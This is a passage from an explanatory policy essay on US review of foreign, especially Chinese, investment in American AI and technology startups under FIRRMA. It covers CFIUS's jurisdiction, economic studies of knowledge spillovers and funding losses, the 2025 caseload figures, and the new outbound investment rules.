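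The Senate had wanted something closer to the Commission's separate list. The bill it passed on June 18, 2018 would have let CFIUS identify additional technologies essential to national security. Hanke, who had helped draft the bill and plainly regretted the change, said that House negotiators removed this power after last-minute lobbying by companies that wanted to expand in China, and left the decision to a process led by Commerce. CFIUS's chair can only recommend additions.

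There was a respectable case for basing the definition on export controls. Kevin Wolf, who had run export controls at Commerce under President Obama, told the September 2017 hearing that CFIUS could act only when there was a transaction, whereas export rules could stop a sensitive technology from reaching China by any route. He also cautioned that controls imposed only by the United States tended to push the work abroad. Cornyn answered that Chinese investors were looking for technologies "still in the cradle", before any export rule applied to them. Under the final definition, that problem remains whenever investors reach a technology before Commerce controls it.

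Much depends on the Commerce Department, as its handling of AI shows. In November 2018 the department asked for comments on 14 broad fields that might contain emerging technologies, including AI and robotics, but it did not later control AI as a whole. In January 2020 it put a temporary control on certain software for training neural networks to analyze geospatial imagery. In January 2025 it issued a rule controlling the weights, or learned parameters, of the most powerful closed AI models, and four months later it said it would rescind the rule.

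An AI startup is therefore a TID US business on technology grounds only if it designs, makes or develops a specific item on one of the lists. A company that designs the advanced AI chips that Commerce has controlled since 2022 qualifies, but renting those chips to train an ordinary chatbot is not enough.

An AI company can be covered because of the data it holds, even if it has no controlled technology. One of the regulation's examples, which FindLaw reproduces, is a credit reporting agency with consumer reports on more than one million people. An AI company with similar records would also be covered, and one that ran certain critical infrastructure might be too.

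### An 8 percent stake under three sets of rules

Suppose a private Chinese company buys 8 percent of an American startup that makes AI software for robots. The investor gets an observer seat on the board but no vote and no vetoes.

Under the old law, CFIUS could not have reviewed the purchase, because an observer who cannot decide or block anything does not have control. Under the Commission's proposal, the observer seat would probably have counted as control, since an observer hears about the company's technology. Review would then have been mandatory, and if the three departments had listed robotics software, the deal would have been illegal regardless of what information the startup offered to withhold.

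Under FIRRMA, the observer seat is enough for CFIUS to review the deal if the startup develops an item on the export control lists, such as a controlled navigation system. The parties would have to file before closing if sending that item to the Chinese company required an export license and no exception applied. CFIUS could then approve the investment, perhaps on condition that the observer leave the room during technical discussions, or send the case to the president. If the startup has no listed technology, sensitive data or critical infrastructure, CFIUS has no more power over the purchase than it had in 2017, even though the observer might hear exactly the same things.

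Suppose the Chinese company instead invests in a fund run by an American general partner, the fund buys the 8 percent, and the company receives only financial reports. The old law would not have covered the company's interest. The Commission's access test might not have covered it either, but the proposed ban, read literally, would have blocked it if the startup's technology was listed. Under FIRRMA, the interest is outside CFIUS's jurisdiction even if the startup makes controlled technology. A seat on the fund's advisory committee would not change that as long as the fund met the conditions of the exception. If the general partner began sending the Chinese company the startup's unpublished designs for a controlled product, the company would have access to technical information, and CFIUS could review its stake.

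## What the wider review has done, and the dispute over its reach

Since Congress passed FIRRMA, economists have studied how much know-how moves abroad through foreign venture stakes and what startups lose when some foreign investors stay away. They found signs of knowledge spillovers, especially to China. They also found that after the law passed, startup funding fell more than the loss of Chinese investors alone would explain. They did not look at AI separately in either line of research.

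### Patents after a foreign investment

Akcigit, Ates and colleagues (2020), in *Fencing off Silicon Valley*, looked for spillovers in patent records. They collected data on investments that 344 corporations from 32 foreign countries made in American startups between 1976 and 2015. They compared patenting in the investor's home country before and after each deal, in the technical categories where the startup held patents.

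Around the time of an investment, applicants from the investor's country filed more patents in those categories and cited more earlier work in them. The investing companies also began to cite the startup's patents more often. The effects were stronger in basic technologies than in narrow applications. For Chinese corporations, the estimates were two to three times as large as for the whole sample.

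This is the best statistical support for the Commission's concern, but it does not prove that the investments caused the extra patents. A company that has decided to enter a field may buy into a startup and expand its own research at the same time, and its patents would then rise even if it learned nothing from the startup. An outside event that changed foreign investment for unrelated reasons would have helped separate the two explanations, but Akcigit and colleagues could not find one, and they called their results suggestive. Patents are also public, so although a citation shows that the investor knew of the startup's work, the investor could have read it without buying shares.

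The sample leaves out independent venture funds, which may learn less. Paine, Townsend and Xu (2025), in *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?*, pointed out that a corporation is closer to the product market and can apply what it learns more easily. Their paper reviews the research on the benefits and costs of screening. Each of them wrote or co-wrote one of the main studies it covers, so it is a useful summary but not an independent check.

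One of those studies, by Fiona Paine, offers more direct evidence about FIRRMA. It compared American and Chinese biotechnology startups that worked on similar therapies and shared a Chinese investor. Before the law, when the American company's drug advanced, the Chinese company's drug tended to be further along too. Afterward this link weakened, and the Chinese startups fell further behind. One would expect this if investors had been passing on know-how and the law had reduced the flow. Other changes in the biotechnology business after 2018 could have contributed, though, and drug development is a poor guide to software.

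### Two companies with Chinese backers

Skyline Software Systems, a Virginia company, makes three-dimensional mapping software that the US Army has funded and that soldiers can use to plan missions. In 2013 it took money from a Beijing company, Terra IT Technology. Akcigit and colleagues, drawing on a 2022 Defense Department report, wrote that Terra now displays Skyline's technology on its website under the heading "military and national defense". This comes closer to a documented transfer than anything in the Commission's 2017 chapter. However, they did not establish whether Terra obtained the technology through its investment or through an ordinary sales agreement, and displaying a finished product does not show that Terra knows how to build it.

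Kateeva, founded by MIT scientists in 2008, developed a printer for the organic displays used in phones and televisions. American venture firms backed it at first but grew impatient with how much capital it needed. In 2016 it raised $88 million in a round led by Chinese investors, including the display makers BOE and TCL. A 2019 loan agreement gave the Chinese investors more control. Founders and senior engineers left, and Paine and colleagues reported that manufacturing and intellectual property "appeared to shift toward China".

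Both sides of the argument can cite Kateeva. Its technology may well have gone to China, but without Chinese money the company might have failed years earlier, and nobody would have had its printer. The loss also seems to have come after the investors gained more control, so it is weaker evidence about what a small stake can do.

### Whether restrictions pay

Akcigit and colleagues built an economic model to weigh these effects. In the model, a startup that cannot raise money at home may turn to a foreign corporation. The investment lets the startup develop its idea but gives the investor's country a chance to catch up. The government can make such investments more expensive. In their basic calculation, the best policy was to lower existing barriers, because the gain in productivity outweighed the spillovers.

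The answer changes if the spillovers also create a large enough military threat. Paine and colleagues explained that higher barriers could be optimal if the security cost reached 2.3 percent of GDP, a figure based on past American spending on nuclear deterrence. With more modest costs, lower barriers were again better in the model. Nobody knows the security cost of venture investment, so the model can't be used to determine whether FIRRMA was worthwhile.

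In the model, restrictions do the most good when the other country is moderately behind, since a country that has already caught up has little left to learn. The Commission's claim that China was "on par" in AI in 2017 therefore weakens its case for review, because blocking Chinese venture investors would have brought less benefit if the claim was true. The case was stronger if the United States still led, as most of the evidence in the Commission's own chapter suggested.

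### What startups lost

The main estimates of FIRRMA's cost come from Paine, in *Essays in Venture Capital and Corporate Finance*, her 2025 doctoral thesis at MIT. She compared industries that the law affected with industries that it largely left alone, before and after 2018. Paine and colleagues summarized the results:

- Chinese venture firms funded about 39 percent fewer startups in the affected industries, relative to the others.
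- The total number of startups that received venture money in the affected industries fell by 10 percent.
- American venture firms that had previously invested alongside Chinese ones cut their investment in US startups by about 29 percent, compared with their investment abroad.

The second result is surprisingly large. Chinese investors had taken part in only about 10 percent of funding rounds in the affected industries, so if 39 percent of those rounds had disappeared, the total would have fallen by roughly 4 percent. Paine argues that the drop was larger because venture firms depend on their usual partners and few outsiders have the specialized knowledge to replace them. The drop was bigger among American firms that had worked with Chinese investors more often, which fits this account.

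Chinese investors supplied some things that were hard to replace with money. American biotechnology startups that had Chinese backers were 22 percent more likely to register drug trials in China. After FIRRMA, startups that had raised Chinese money found it harder to raise their next round, and biotechnology companies among them were more likely to suspend drug projects or license them out. Paine also estimated how novel startups' businesses were from the text of their websites, and found that first-round money went to less innovative companies after the law.

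Comparing industries has the advantage of excluding anything that reduced Chinese investment equally across the economy, such as a general drop in money leaving China. But tariffs, export controls and American suspicion of Chinese partners also increased in these years, and they may have affected the same high-technology industries most. If so, the estimated effect of FIRRMA would include some of their effects. The estimates would also overstate the loss to the whole economy if investors moved money from affected industries to unaffected ones.

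The venture industry had warned of such harm before the law passed. In *When Innovation and Capital Go Global*, Kupor (2018) noted that the American share of the world's venture capital had fallen from 90 percent to 53 percent in twenty years, and saw foreign money as part of the solution. The falling share is weak evidence that American companies need foreign money, because venture capital could have grown elsewhere without any shortage at home. Paine's results are better evidence, since they show that American investors did not fill the gap.

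### Did Chinese investment fall?

Accounts of the overall trend conflict. In VoxEU's *Cross border venture capital technology flows and national security*, Akcigit and colleagues cited anecdotal reports that Chinese investment in new American ventures had dropped sharply. In the 2023 revision of their paper, they instead described it as robust, based on a 2021 study. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2022 that Chinese investment in American private markets had not decreased, but warned that these markets were too opaque for firm conclusions.

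Paine's 39 percent figure measures how much further Chinese activity fell in some industries than in others. The overall decline could have been large or small, so the figure does not resolve the disagreement.

FIRRMA was only one possible cause of any decline. The value of funding rounds with Chinese investors fell by nearly half in 2016, two years before the law, according to Brown and Singh's figures. Beijing was tightening its limits on money leaving the country at about that time. Even Hangzhou's own fund, Westlake Ventures, was still waiting to move most of its capital abroad.

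Property investment followed a similar path. *Historical Patterns and Recent Impacts of Chinese Investors* (2023), a paper on real estate, quotes Neil Brookes of the property firm Knight Frank, who said that Chinese outbound capital fell by 83 percent in the 12 months from 2018 to 2019. He attributed this largely to trade wars and Chinese government efforts to keep money at home. The fall shows how much investment could change for reasons that had little to do with CFIUS's power over minority stakes, although his figure does not measure venture investment.

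### The caseload in 2025

CFIUS published its latest statistics on August 7, 2026, as the law firm Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026) reported. The committee now receives fewer full notices than in 2017, but it also handles the short declarations that FIRRMA introduced:

| | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | 237 | 187 | 286 | 207 |
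| Declarations | none | 126 | 154 | 140 |
| Investigations | 172 | 88 | 163 | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn | 74 | 29 | 88 | 61 |
| Presidential decisions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Parties withdrew 61 filings in 2025 and refiled in 51 of those cases, often to gain time to negotiate conditions. They abandoned the other ten deals, seven over security concerns and three for commercial reasons. In both presidential decisions, the president prohibited the purchase and ordered the buyer to sell.

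Chinese investors accounted for 33 notices, more than investors from any other country. This figure counts a deal again each time the parties refile, and CFIUS noted that Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada led when it counted each deal only once. Chinese investors also filed five declarations.

Chinese investors accounted for only eight of the year's 166 filings for American critical technology companies, compared with 20 for Japanese investors and 16 for French investors. The low number could mean that Chinese investors had given up on such companies, stopped asking for the rights that trigger review, or, in some cases, failed to file. The annual report doesn't break out AI companies or separate minority stakes from takeovers, so it cannot show how often CFIUS has used its newest power on an AI startup.

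In 2025, CFIUS cleared 92 of 140 declarations. It took about a week to accept a declaration and then 30 days on average to answer it. Cases that went to investigation took 83 days on average. These figures exclude government shutdowns, which stopped the clock on pending cases. One shutdown lasted from October 1 to November 12, 2025.

CFIUS has also addressed the lack of monitoring that Brown and Singh criticized. At the end of 2025, it was monitoring 234 sets of conditions, and its agencies had made 40 site visits that year. The conditions can include limits on sharing technical information and on communication between a company and its investor.

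### Two reported forced sales

The law requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential, so most of what the public knows about its reviews of individual startups comes from the press. In 2017 the Commission named PatientsLikeMe, an online service where patients share health information, as a company with a Chinese investor. The investor was iCarbonX, a Shenzhen company that applies AI to health data. CNBC reported in April 2019 that CFIUS was forcing iCarbonX to sell its stake, and the American insurer UnitedHealth bought PatientsLikeMe that June. CNBC described the stake as a majority, which CFIUS could have reviewed under the old control test. The case is therefore better evidence of the committee's growing interest in health data than of a need for power to review small stakes.

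The case of Rain, an AI chip startup, is closer to what the 2018 law was meant to cover. Prosperity7, a venture fund backed by the Saudi oil company Aramco, led a $25 million round in Rain in 2022. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the US government had made the fund sell its shares after a CFIUS review. The case suggests that CFIUS was willing to undo a completed venture investment in AI hardware, but it reveals little about Chinese venture capital, because the investor was Saudi and there is no public evidence that Rain's designs leaked.

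### Deals and transfers that review misses

The main dispute is still over limited partners. The China Project's *Under-the-radar private Chinese investments are a blind spot for U.S. regulators* argued that CFIUS has no authority over Chinese institutions that become limited partners in American private equity and venture funds, and that the industry had lobbied for this exception. Outsiders can rarely tell whether an investor meets the conditions of the exception, since funds usually keep their investors and agreements private.

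City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, called for better enforcement of disclosure rules so that officials could see who owns and finances a startup. Paine and colleagues agreed with the venture industry that fund managers are usually the ones with direct access to technical information, but thought that treating limited partners differently created loopholes that needed monitoring. None of the studies described above measures what limited partners learn. Disclosure would help show what they learn, and it would cost startups less than a ban on Chinese money in American funds.

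Some deals escape review because nobody files. CFIUS identified thousands of possible unfiled transactions in 2025, from sources such as public tips, news stories and commercial databases. It investigated 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. In two cases, it formally found that parties had broken the mandatory filing rules. The small number of requests may mean that most of the unfiled deals were harmless or outside CFIUS's powers, or that the staff could look closely at only a few. The published figures are not enough to tell which.

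Chinese companies can also acquire know-how without investing. In a May 2019 staff report for the Commission, Sean O'Connor listed venture capital, joint ventures, licensing, cyber espionage and talent recruitment as ways they obtain American technology. An engineer who leaves a startup for a job in Shenzhen takes years of experience along, and CFIUS has no transaction to examine. Paine and colleagues warned that if know-how moves freely with people, restricting investment will do little good.

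AI capabilities can also be transferred through model distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. This requires access to the stronger model, perhaps through an ordinary customer account, but no investment in the company that made it. Export controls, terms of service and limits on suspicious accounts may help prevent it, but wider powers over venture funds would not.

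These other routes weaken the case for screening but don't eliminate it. A board observer may learn about a startup's failures and plans, which would not appear in a model's answers, and closing one route can still slow a competitor. But a costly restriction on one route is harder to justify the more other routes remain open.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

On February 21, 2025, President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum that promised easier access for allied investors. It directed officials to use CFIUS and other legal tools to restrict investment in technology and other strategic sectors by people affiliated with China. It also called for stronger authority over greenfield investments, which the Commission had wanted in 2017. The memorandum did not change the statute, and Congress would have to act before CFIUS could review all greenfield projects.

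The Treasury started a pilot program in 2025 for "known investors" from allies. Investors supply detailed information about themselves before they have a deal to file, so that CFIUS can work faster once they file one. The Treasury also set up an office of scientists, engineers and data specialists to help examine investments, and it opened a new filing portal on July 29, 2026.

Treating investors differently makes some sense because Akcigit and colleagues found that spillovers to Chinese corporations were unusually large. It could also reduce the funding lost to screening if trusted investors replaced some of the Chinese capital, although Paine's work suggests they could not easily replace Chinese investors' contacts.

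The US government has also begun to regulate American investment in China. President Biden signed an executive order on this in August 2023. The resulting rules, in force since January 2025, require Americans to report certain investments in Chinese semiconductor, quantum computing and AI companies and prohibit others. The concern is that American investors bring expertise and contacts as well as money, much as Chinese investors were thought to take know-how home from Silicon Valley.

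The Treasury proposed a major expansion of outbound investment controls on October 22, 2026. *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would cover AI, chip and biotechnology deals in China and Russia. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* calls the prohibitions uncharacteristically broad for an administration that had mostly taken a relaxed approach to technology controls.

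The proposal was still open for comment in early December and is due to become final by March 2027. China Money Network's *China Biotech Deals Face Uncertainty as Proposed US Curbs Reshape Investment* (2026) reported that the proposal could ban American equity investments and joint ventures with Chinese biotechnology companies but would still permit licensing. Investors were already delaying or restructuring deals, and some were considering licenses instead of shared ownership.
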